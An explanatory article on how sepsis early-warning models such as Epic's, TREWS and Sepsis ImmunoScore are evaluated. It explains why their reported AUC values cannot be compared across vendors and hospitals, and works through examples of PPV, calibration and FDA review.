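# Commercial machine-learning sepsis early-warning systems: why their reported AUC values cannot be compared across vendors

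## How a sepsis alert works and what the AUC measures

A sepsis early-warning system is hospital software that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, and alerts staff when a score is high. Some hospitals build their own and many buy one, often from Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records whose sepsis model runs in hundreds of US hospitals. Vendors and researchers usually summarize a system's accuracy with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The AUC is 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance and 1 if every patient with sepsis scores higher than every patient without it.

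A hospital choosing between two products will naturally compare their AUCs, but the value of that comparison depends on how each AUC was calculated. Comparing them is difficult partly because doctors often disagree about which patients have sepsis.

### Sepsis and the reasons to catch it early

Sepsis is the body's extreme reaction to an infection, and without fast treatment it can quickly lead to organ failure and death. The infection is usually bacterial and most often starts in the lungs, gut, skin or urinary tract, according to *About Sepsis* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice.

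Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics, support for blood flow to the organs and sometimes surgery, and they want to start early. Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, studied 29,647 adults who came to 67 Michigan hospitals with presumed bacterial sepsis. They called antibiotics timely if patients with low blood pressure received them within three hours of arrival, or other patients within five. After adjustment for severity of illness, other diseases and symptoms, 30-day mortality was 18.9% with timely antibiotics and 21.0% with delayed ones. If timing explains the whole gap, prompt treatment averts roughly one death for every 48 patients. It may not explain all of it, because patients were not randomly assigned to early or late treatment. Among patients with low blood pressure, the gap was only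 0.8 percentage points and could have been chance. Conlon and colleagues suspect that their three-hour cutoff hid an effect in this group, because even most of its "delayed" patients got antibiotics fairly soon.

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international treatment guidelines, recommends giving antimicrobials, ideally within one hour, when sepsis is probable or definite. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, it suggests investigating rapidly first, then treating within three hours if the concern persists. It rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for both time limits and moderate for screening acutely ill, high-risk patients. Treating everyone immediately is not a solution, because antibiotics have side effects, some of them severe, and their use increases resistance.

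No single test can establish whether a patient has sepsis. *Diagnostic Challenges in Sepsis* quotes the current consensus definition, "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". A laboratory test can show that the kidneys are failing, for example, but a doctor has to judge whether the patient has an infection and whether it caused the failure. Cultures, in which a laboratory tries to grow the microbe from a sample, often take two days or more to give a useful result and can miss the infection altogether (Lopansri, Miller and colleagues, 2019, *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*).

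*Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable* (Rhee, Kadri and colleagues, 2016) shows how far physicians' judgments diverge. In the study, 94 physicians, nearly all of them intensive-care specialists, judged five written cases. Each case described the whole hospital stay, so the physicians had the benefit of hindsight. Their agreement was 0.29 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the one case written to be unmistakable, kappa fell to 0.11. On two of the cases, the physicians split almost evenly over whether the patient had severe sepsis or septic shock. Only about one in six of the physicians contacted took part, and the official vocabulary has changed since, but the disagreements were mostly about infection and organ damage, which remain central to the definition.

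Agreement looks better in real patients but is still far from complete. Lopansri and colleagues compared attending physicians' first impressions of 249 intensive-care patients with the later judgments of an outside expert panel, and found a kappa of 0.58. They used a different version of the statistic, so the two studies' values cannot be compared directly. Chest infections were the hardest to agree on.

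Anyone who tests a sepsis model therefore has to choose a rule for deciding, from patients' records, which of them had sepsis. Several such rules are in use, and each also sets a time zero, the moment when sepsis is considered to have begun.

### From the record to the bedside

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough, and her daughter says she has been confused since the morning. A nurse measures her temperature, pulse, blood pressure and breathing rate and types them into the electronic record. The record already contains her age, past diagnoses and earlier hospital visits. Laboratory results and drugs are added over the next few hours.

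The hospital in this example runs version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists inputs that include vital signs, laboratory values, diagnoses, nursing assessments, medications and procedures. The model has 66 input features and is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, a long series of small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score. Each tree is fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The model produces a new score between 0 and 100 for each patient every 15 minutes.

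Suppose the woman's score starts at 9, rises to 16 as her breathing quickens, and reaches 31 when her white-cell count comes back high. The early values are not very reliable. Epic found that scores from the first hour vary considerably when no complete blood count is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) discarded them on Epic's advice.

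The system sends an alert only when the score reaches the alert threshold. Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, but each health system chooses its own value. With a threshold of 25, the woman's score of 31 triggers an alert that prompts a clinician to consider treatment for sepsis. Someone examines her and perhaps draws blood for cultures, and a doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.

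Each hospital also chooses who receives the alert. When Duke University Hospital planned Sepsis Watch, its own model, experience with an earlier alert had suggested that frontline staff were too tired of alerts to be the right recipients. The clinical team sent the alerts to rapid-response nurses instead, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

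Fifteen minutes later the model scores the woman again, and her score may well still be above the threshold. Across the four US health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median number of scores per patient ranged from 11 to 93. A hospital can silence repeat alerts. When Wong and colleagues simulated suppressing further alerts for eight hours after each one, the total fell substantially, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

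### Counting pairs

The AUC can be defined without a curve, by pairing each patient who had sepsis (a case) with each patient who did not (a non-case). It is the share of these pairs in which the case scored higher, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose two cases scored 80 and 40, and three non-cases scored 60, 30 and 10. Pairing each case with each non-case gives six pairs. The case with 80 scored higher than all three non-cases. The case with 40 scored higher than the non-cases with 30 and 10 but lower than the one with 60. The case scored higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

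The AUC is also the area under a curve that plots the share of cases scoring at or above the alert threshold against the share of non-cases doing so, as the threshold falls from the top of the scale. In the example, a threshold of 80 catches one of the two cases and no non-cases, so the curve first rises to 1/2. It then runs a third of the way to the right at that height, rises to 1 when the threshold reaches 40, and stays there for the remaining two thirds. The area underneath is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 5/6.

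The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If all five scores were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, although no patient would reach a threshold of 25. The AUC also does not depend on the number of patients without sepsis, as long as the distribution of their scores stays the same. If ten patients instead of one had each of the scores 60, 30 and 10, 50 of the 60 pairs would be in the right order, and the AUC would still be 0.83. But at a threshold of 40, staff would receive false alarms for ten patients instead of one.

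### What happens at a threshold

Measures of accuracy at a threshold are easier to follow in a larger group, such as 10,000 patients of whom 3% have sepsis. Suppose a system alerts on 60% of the patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 180 | 970 | 1,150 |
| No alert | 120 | 8,730 | 8,850 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 60% is the sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that the system flags, and the 90% is the specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Both are calculated from which patients actually have sepsis, which ward staff don't yet know when an alert arrives. A nurse responding to an alert needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be sepsis, which here is 180 out of 1,150, or about 16%. One divided by the PPV gives the number needed to evaluate, so staff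 check an average of 6.4 patients to find one with sepsis. Another 120 patients with sepsis never trigger an alert.

The invented numbers are not far from measured ones. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of their four health systems so that version 2 of Epic's model caught 60% of cases. Specificity then ranged from 83% to 96% and PPV from 13% to 26%. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy of the model in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, where a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases. More than a fifth of all visits reached that threshold, the PPV was 11.4%, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 hospital visits per true case.

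PPVs are this low because patients without sepsis are so numerous. In the table they outnumber the cases 32 to 1, so even a tenth of them swamps the true alerts. The general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of patients who have sepsis. Keep the same sensitivity and specificity but let 6% of patients have sepsis, and the PPV rises to 28%. At 1.5% it falls to 8%.

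Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, illustrate the effect of low prevalence with an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus, so her chance of infection after the positive result was around 4%.

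Alerts can be correct more often at the hospital with the lower AUC if sepsis is more common there. In the four-system study, Epic's model had an AUC of 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. At equal sensitivity, though, 20% of alerts were correct in Cleveland and 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was about three and a half times as common among the Oregon patients.

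Some researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which does change with prevalence. The curve plots precision (another name for PPV) against recall (another name for sensitivity) at every threshold. A common approximation of the area averages the PPV each time lowering the threshold flags another case. With the five patients from before, the PPV is 1 at a threshold of 80 and 2/3 at a threshold of 40, for an average of 0.83. With ten patients at each non-case score, the second PPV drops to 2/12 and the average to 0.58, while the AUC stays the same.

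A model that ranks patients at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence of sepsis, whereas its AUC is about 0.5 at any prevalence. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 and an AUPRC of 0.24 for the same model on the same patients, 2.9% of whom had sepsis under the definition used for training. An AUPRC of 0.24 is about eight times what random scores would produce, but it still reflects a great many false alerts. Because the AUPRC depends on prevalence, it is no better than the AUC for comparing products across hospitals with different rates of sepsis.

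### What the AUC leaves out

A hospital uses one alert threshold, or a few, but the AUC covers all possible thresholds, including those that would produce too many alerts for staff to handle. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two example scores. The first has an AUC of 0.93. At a threshold that catches 85% of deteriorating patients, it produces 16 alerts a day per 100 inpatients, and one in nine is correct. The second has an AUC of 0.88 and catches 70% of these patients with six alerts a day per 100 inpatients, of which about one in three is correct. A ward short of nurses might sensibly prefer the second. A score with a lower AUC can perform better at the threshold a hospital uses because the two scores' ROC curves cross.

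A real system can also have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.953 for a simple five-variable model in an emergency department. At the threshold its developers had chosen in advance, only 5.8% of alerts were correct, and the median number of false alerts per day was nearly ten. The published rates imply that only about 4 patients in 1,000 had severe sepsis.

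Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that the AUC can mislead buyers of early-warning scores, and they advise against showing the curve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject this criticism. They argue that the AUC correctly measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases, whether the disease is rare or common, and was never meant to account for the consequences of false alarms. They criticize the AUPRC for mixing separation with prevalence. But they also hold that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, and they want calibration and a measure of clinical benefit reported beside it. Both groups accept that the AUC measures ranking and that hospitals should not buy a system based on it alone.

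Calibration is the match between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the disease. The AUC cannot detect poor calibration because it uses only the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of an ovarian cancer model with an AUC of 0.91, where 23% more of the women had cancer than the model predicted. With Epic's version 2, a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues put the average gap between predicted and observed risk at about five percentage points, which is large when fewer than 3% of patients have sepsis. The same score can also mean different things in different places. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

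The AUC also doesn't measure how early an alert comes when each hospital visit is counted once, by its highest score before time zero, as in many evaluations. The woman with the cough would contribute the same amount to the AUC whether she reached her peak of 31 ten hours before time zero or only ten minutes before, though an alert ten minutes before would hardly have helped her. The relevant measure is lead time, the interval between the first alert and time zero in patients whom the system correctly flags. At the threshold of 9, Dutta and colleagues found a median lead time of 3.4 hours, but for a quarter of those patients it was under an hour. Wong and colleagues found median lead times of 1.9 to 10.3 hours at the four systems in their study.

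An AUC also doesn't show how often high scores will occur or how much work the resulting alarms will create. *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* finds this gap in the conventional measures generally. The workload depends on the threshold, the number of patients, how the hospital handles repeat alerts and how long each check takes.

Suppose one vendor reports an AUC of 0.90 and another reports 0.80. In the first vendor's test, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it nine times in ten. In the second vendor's test, this happened eight times in ten. If the vendors tested on different patients and used different rules for deciding who had sepsis, a hospital cannot tell from these two figures which product to buy.

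## The commercial systems and the accuracy their makers report

Makers of sepsis systems have reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.95. Most of their products, including Epic's model, run in the background and score every adult in the hospital. Sepsis ImmunoScore, from the Chicago company Prenosis, instead returns a single score when a doctor who already suspects a serious infection orders it.

This difference affects the AUC regardless of the algorithm's quality. A monitor's AUC improves when it ranks a patient with sepsis above someone who came in with a sprained ankle, whereas ImmunoScore's AUC depends on how well it separates patients with sepsis from others who looked ill enough for a doctor to order a blood culture.

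### Epic's two models

Epic released version 1 of its model in 2018. It is a penalized logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. The penalty keeps the weights small, which reduces the effect of quirks in the training records. Every hospital gets the same weights. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for this version, but outside researchers later measured lower values. Wong and colleagues suggest that Epic's "nonclinical" labels for sepsis and the model's use of antibiotics as an input may help explain the gap.

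For version 2, the tree ensemble from 2022, Epic sets the structure and the list of inputs, and each buyer fits the model to its own past records. Mass General Brigham fitted its model to about 250,000 hospital visits from the first five months of 2023.

Two papers from 2026 report different AUCs for Epic's own tests of version 2. Wong and colleagues report 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 to 0.88 at the three health systems whose records Epic used for training, with each visit counted once and sepsis defined by Sepsis-3. Neither paper explains the difference. Epic may have updated its results or run the test in more than one way, but it shares its full account of the model's development only with customers.

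The discrepancy is small. A bigger reason for caution is that Epic's figures show how models built this way performed at three other health systems, whereas a new customer will run one trained on its own patients, and that model could do better or worse. Epic also reported a PPV of 14% to 20% at a threshold that catches 60% of cases, so at least four in five alerts were false even in the vendor's own tests.

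Epic counted 125 health care organizations running version 1 of its sepsis model in May 2025 and 78 running version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 organizations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. Version 2 was more accurate than version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

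### TREWS and Sepsis ImmunoScore

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), and Bayesian Health sells it. TREWS monitors patients in emergency departments, wards and intensive care. It uses machine learning on 115 items from each patient's record and shows staff a flag reading "Sepsis Risk High".

Its predecessor, TREWScore, appeared in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2015. TREWScore was a regression model for predicting septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, in intensive-care patients, and its developers reported an AUC of 0.83. That figure is weak evidence of the accuracy of the current product, which screens for sepsis of any severity throughout the hospital.

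A later study in *Nature Medicine* followed TREWS in use. Medical Device Network, a trade news site, reports that the system detected 82% of cases and that patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when doctors responded to its alerts in time. 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff, cites a Johns Hopkins release and describes the 18% as a cut in sepsis mortality. The study is weaker evidence than this wording suggests, because wards that respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways. The Johns Hopkins release also lists Cleveland Clinic, MemorialCare in California and the University of Rochester among the health systems that deployed TREWS in 2023.

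ImmunoScore is a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the training patients. It uses up to 22 measurements, including two blood proteins, procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, that hospitals do not routinely measure in these patients. If the 12 required measurements have not arrived after three and a half hours, the software returns no result. Otherwise it gives a score from 0 to 100 and a risk category of low, medium, high or very high. Prenosis has locked the model, so every hospital uses the same version. The diagnostics company Roche lists the product on its online marketplace.

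### What US regulators have reviewed

MedTech Dive reported in 2024 that hospitals were already using sepsis tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not reviewed. They were doing so despite 2022 FDA guidance that software giving a risk score for a condition should be regulated as a medical device.

On April 2, 2024, ImmunoScore became the first AI tool for sepsis to receive FDA authorization. No similar device was on the market, so Prenosis used the "De Novo" route, in which the FDA creates a new category of device and sets requirements for it. TREWS followed on April 30, 2026, through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold. Bayesian Health chose ImmunoScore for that comparison. Bayesian Health (2026) calls TREWS the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this clearance, which implies that Epic's monitor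 had not received it by then.

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence for its 2024 decision on the model. Prenosis tested the model on stored records and frozen blood samples from 746 adults at three hospitals, all of whom had a blood-culture order. Three physicians read each patient's record and had to decide whether an infection had caused organ dysfunction, even when they were unsure.

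The AUC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86) when the majority judgment of the three physicians was the reference standard. It rose to 0.84 for the same model when the analysis included only patients on whom all three physicians agreed. This restriction excluded about a quarter of the patients, presumably the hardest to classify.

Both values exceeded the goal of 0.75 that Prenosis had set in advance. The main test, though, was whether sepsis became more common with each higher risk category, and it did, rising from 3% of patients in the low category to 70% in the very high one.

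ImmunoScore's approved use covers patients "having or developing" sepsis, and most of the cases in the study already had it. Of the 151 patients with sepsis within 24 hours, 99 had developed it before the score came back. The published counts allow a rough AUC for each group, by pairing cases with non-cases and treating two patients in the same risk category as a tie:

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Approximate AUC |
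|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis began before the result | 2 | 12 | 72 | 13 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis began after the result | 5 | 8 | 29 | 10 | 0.75 |
| No sepsis | 225 | 137 | 175 | 10 | |

Both values are somewhat low because they were calculated from four categories, which are coarser than the full score, and the gap between them could be chance because there were only 52 later cases. Still, an AUC of 0.81 for the two groups combined does not measure how well ImmunoScore predicts sepsis that has yet to begin.

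Two of the three test hospitals, in Michigan and Chicago, also supplied 180 of the 366 patients in the tuning set, which Prenosis used to check the model before locking it. The summary nevertheless describes all three hospitals as independent of the sites used to train and tune the model.

The FDA's (2026) clearance file for TREWS describes a larger study of a broader group. It covered 7,732 visits to four hospitals, including people who came to the emergency department for any reason. A computer first set aside visits with no signs of infection and organ dysfunction, and physicians judged the rest. They found sepsis in 233 visits, or about 3%.

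TREWS flagged 185 of the 233 within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4% that includes flags raised after onset. Among visits without sepsis, 89.5% produced no flag. The study's goal was for the lower ends of the confidence intervals for both rates to exceed 80%, but TREWS missed the sensitivity target, with a lower end of 74.2%. The FDA still cleared it based on the "totality" of its performance, including its PPV of 11.7% (221 of 1,895 flags were correct).

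Medical Device Network attributes the clearance to the *Nature Medicine* study, but the accuracy figures in the FDA's file come from this separate one.

The file gives no AUC, and nobody can calculate one from the published numbers, because a sensitivity of 79.4% and a false-alarm rate of 10.5% fix only one point on the ROC curve. The curve never falls from left to right, so its height is at most 0.794 before that point and at least 0.794 after it. The area under the curve is therefore at least 0.794 × 0.895, or 0.71, and at most 1 − (0.105 × 0.206), or 0.98. ImmunoScore's AUC of 0.81 lies well inside that range.

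Neither route required a test against a competitor on the same patients. The FDA (2024) requires makers of this type of device to test it on data from representative patients, keep those data separate from the training data, and compare the device's output with a "ground truth" that they can justify clinically. They must also report objective measures of performance. The FDA lists sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios as examples, but not the AUC. Two companies can therefore meet the same requirements with different patients, standards for sepsis and measures of accuracy.

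The 510(k) file for TREWS compares its purpose, users, inputs and outputs with those of ImmunoScore, and compares results from TREWS's own study with what the FDA already knew about ImmunoScore. The file states that sepsis was rarer among the TREWS patients and concludes that, considering this difference, the flags performed equivalently. The public summary does not show how much allowance was made for the difference in sepsis rates. "Substantially equivalent" is a legal finding that lets Bayesian Health sell TREWS, and it does not mean that the two systems are equally accurate.

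### A larger test of ImmunoScore

In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson, Updike and colleagues (2026) tested the locked model on 6,027 patients at seven US hospitals. The team includes Akhil Bhargava and other Prenosis employees. Each patient had a blood culture ordered between 2018 and 2025, and the team used an automated version of Sepsis-3 to identify who had sepsis within 24 hours of that order.

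ImmunoScore's AUC for sepsis was 0.82. On the same patients, the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, reached 0.72. Procalcitonin alone reached 0.70, and four other scores and tests did worse. ImmunoScore also had the highest AUCs for predicting death in hospital (0.80) and admission to intensive care (0.74).

One objection is that the Sepsis-3 definition includes a rise in the SOFA score, which shares several inputs with ImmunoScore. Watson and colleagues therefore repeated the test using diagnosis codes for severe sepsis as the standard. ImmunoScore's AUC slipped to 0.80, while SOFA's fell to 0.64. This supports their claim that ImmunoScore adds information beyond SOFA.

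The study was only partly independent. The model had been trained on data from earlier patients at three hospitals. None of those patients were in the study, but about 35% of the study's patients came from the same three hospitals. AUCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.71 to 0.84.

The overall AUC is almost the same as in the 2024 file, but the sepsis rates within the risk categories changed. In the low category, 8% of patients had sepsis, compared with 3% in the earlier study. In the very high category, 84% did, up from 70%. Sepsis was also more common in the new sample overall, at 35% of patients against 22%, and software rather than physicians determined who had it. The AUC does not reflect the difference between 3% and 8%, which would matter a great deal to a doctor who uses a "low" result to decide against antibiotics.

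This comparison used the same patients, which is what buyers need, but included no other company's AI. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare ImmunoScore with proprietary algorithms, some of which might have more competitive AUCs.

### Sepsis Watch, InSight and the European tools

Duke has licensed Sepsis Watch, the model whose alerts go to rapid-response nurses. It uses a statistical method to fill the gaps between measurements and a recurrent neural network to process a patient's data as a sequence. In *JAMIA Open* in 2020, its developers reported an AUC of 0.88 for predicting sepsis within four hours among adults in Duke's hospital. They defined sepsis by signs of inflammation, a blood-culture order and evidence of organ failure.

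The American company Dascena built InSight from boosted decision trees that need only six vital signs. In 2018, its team reported in *BMJ Open* that InSight detected sepsis with an AUC of 0.92 and severe sepsis with an AUC of 0.87 in emergency, ward and intensive-care patients. Both figures measure detection at onset rather than early warning.

NAVOY Sepsis, from the Swedish company AlgoDx, is a neural network for intensive care. The company's 2021 paper in *JMIR Formative Research* gives an AUC of 0.90 for predictions up to three hours before onset, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

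SepsisFinder, from the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, is a causal probabilistic network, a model that represents diseases and their signs as linked probabilities. Dutta and colleagues quote its reported AUC as 0.95, from past records only, with sepsis in 9.7% of the sample, and its AUPRC as 0.19. In their own study, Epic's version 2 had a lower AUC (0.89) but a higher AUPRC (0.24), even though sepsis was less than a third as common. One likely explanation is that the studies counted different things, for example separate predictions in one and whole hospital visits in the other.

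COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego, is a useful non-commercial comparison. In *npj Digital Medicine* in 2021, its developers reported AUCs of roughly 0.93 to 0.95 for patients in emergency departments and intensive care. The model does not score patients whose data differ too much from its training data, so the patients left in the AUC calculation may be easier to classify.

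The university has also studied whether COMPOSER reduces deaths. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) describes a comparison of more than 6,000 admissions before and after the system went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, which the researchers estimate is about 60 fewer deaths a year. The study was not randomized, so other changes over the same period could account for some of the fall.

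### The makers' figures side by side

The table lists the makers' accuracy figures for TREWS, ImmunoScore and Epic's models. "Not given" means that the detail is missing from the public account of that figure.

| System and source | Setting | Definition of sepsis | Horizon | Unit of evaluation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Epic's figure | Not given | Nonclinical labels | Not given | Not given | 0.76–0.83 |
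| Epic version 2, in Wong and colleagues | Three sites, wards not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.83–0.86 |
| Epic version 2, in Dutta and colleagues | Three health systems, wards not given | Sepsis-3 | Not given | Hospital visit | 0.84–0.88 |
| TREWScore, 2015 paper | Intensive care | Septic shock | Any time before onset | Patient | 0.83 |
| TREWS, in the FDA file | Emergency department, wards and intensive care | Physicians' review after computer screening | Within 24 hours of onset, before or after | Hospital visit | Not given |
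| ImmunoScore, in Innolitics | Patients with a blood-culture order | Physicians applying Sepsis-3 | 24 hours | One score per patient | 0.81 or 0.84 |
| ImmunoScore, in Watson and colleagues | Patients with a blood-culture order | Automated Sepsis-3 | 24 hours | One score per visit | 0.82 |

TREWScore's AUC of 0.83 is for septic shock in intensive care, while ImmunoScore's 0.82 is for sepsis of any severity in patients with a suspected infection, so the similar values don't show that the two systems are equally accurate. Epic's 0.84 to 0.88 is higher than both, but the gap could come entirely from differences between the patients. Wong and colleagues observe that version 2's AUC was generally lower than those reported for COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch. That comparison has the same weakness because the figures come from separate studies.

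The companies disagree about which patients make the fairer test. Watson and colleagues argue that monitors have high AUCs because most of the people they score clearly do not have sepsis, citing the PPV of under 12% in the TREWS file. Suchi Saria, the Johns Hopkins professor who led the work on TREWS, argues in 24x7 that screening has to start before anyone suspects sepsis, because it may have been developing for hours or days by the time a clinician does.

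Each argument suits the purpose of its own product. Watson and colleagues accept that ImmunoScore cannot find a patient whom nobody suspects of having sepsis, because no one will order the test. A monitor's AUC across all patients is a poor guide to how well it would sort the ones a doctor is already worried about. Watson and colleagues suggest using both, with a monitor's alert prompting an order for ImmunoScore. A hospital that did so would be testing a different group of patients from those in either study, so it could not assume an AUC of 0.82 there.

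## The same product tested at different hospitals

Every hospital that runs version 1 of Epic's model uses the same weights, so any difference in its AUC between hospitals must come from the hospitals, their patients or the way researchers ran the test. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs from outside tests of version 1 range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

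### The dispute over version 1

The best-known of these tests, by a University of Michigan team, appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The team, which included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who later worked on the four-system study of version 2, found an AUC of 0.63, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers described their study as the first independent validation of the model, which 170 Epic customers were using at the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

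The team examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%. The team identified these cases by combining the CDC's surveillance criteria with a second rule, which required a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other.

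At a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended for version 1, the model alerted on 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. Of those, 843 involved sepsis, so the PPV was 12% and staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. The model never alerted on the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Specificity was 83%.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to flag a broad group of patients. It said a higher threshold would produce fewer false positives and suit attending physicians and nurses better. Epic also said the study had skipped the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model.

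The complaint about the threshold matters for the number of false alerts, but at a higher threshold the model would also have caught fewer than 33% of the cases. The choice of threshold does not explain the AUC of 0.63, because AUC covers every possible threshold. The rest of Epic's statement suggests that by tuning it meant choosing thresholds for different kinds of staff. If so, tuning does not explain the AUC either, because version 1's weights are the same everywhere.

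Epic and the researchers also drew opposite conclusions from the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics promptly. The researchers pointed out that these patients made up only 7% of all sepsis cases. Epic replied that the model would probably have identified 183 people who might otherwise have been missed. Both statements are compatible with the data, but neither includes the work of evaluating flagged patients. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, so staff would have evaluated about 38 patients for each of the 183. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long an evaluation takes and how much sooner the patient gets treated.

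Singh explained the gap in AUC in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), saying that Epic isn't wrong in its analysis but that "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores that raised the alarm only after a clinician had acted. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute likewise describes Epic's definition as based on treatment and care.

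An editorial published with the study, from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente, offered another possible reason. It argued that a model that succeeds in one setting or period may not work in another, according to Fierce Healthcare. Epic built and tested version 1 on 405,000 patient encounters, but that does not guarantee the same accuracy on Michigan's patients. The Michigan study cannot show which explanation matters more, because both the hospital and the definition of sepsis differed from Epic's.

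### One formula in Greenville, Michigan and Houston

The same formula performed much better at a hospital in Greenville, South Carolina, at around the same time. In *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023) studied 11,512 adult inpatient stays at a 746-bed trauma center, with discharges from January 2018 to July 2019. They report an AUC of 0.834. At a threshold of 5, the model flagged 86% of sepsis cases, and 34% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

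Version 1 had similar false-alarm rates at the two hospitals, flagging 17% of patients without sepsis in Michigan and 19% in Greenville. But it flagged 33% of patients with sepsis in Michigan and 86% in Greenville. A threshold of 5 instead of 6 can't explain the difference in detection, since a lower threshold would also have raised the false-alarm rate.

Part of the difference probably comes from how sepsis was defined. Cull and colleagues identified it from diagnosis codes, much as Singh says Epic did. A code shows that doctors diagnosed sepsis at some point during the stay, but not when. Evaluators therefore have no time zero after which to discard scores, so a score that rose only after treatment began can count as a success. Diagnosis codes also miss patients whose sepsis nobody recognized, and these patients may be the hardest for a model to find.

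Greenville's AUC has another oddity. It is exactly the average of the reported sensitivity (86.0%) and specificity (80.8%), which is what the AUC would be if it were calculated from the alerts alone, ignoring the scores behind them. To see why, call the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *p*. A case outranks a non-case if the case triggered an alert and the non-case did not, which happens in a share *s* × *p* of pairs. If both triggered an alert, or neither did, the pair is a tie and counts as half. The total is

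*s* × *p* + ½ × [*s* × (1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*) × *p*] = (*s* + *p*) / 2.

The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the AUC of the full scores was probably higher than 0.834, because the scores also rank patients within the flagged and unflagged groups. In Michigan, the alerts alone give an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.63 for the full scores.

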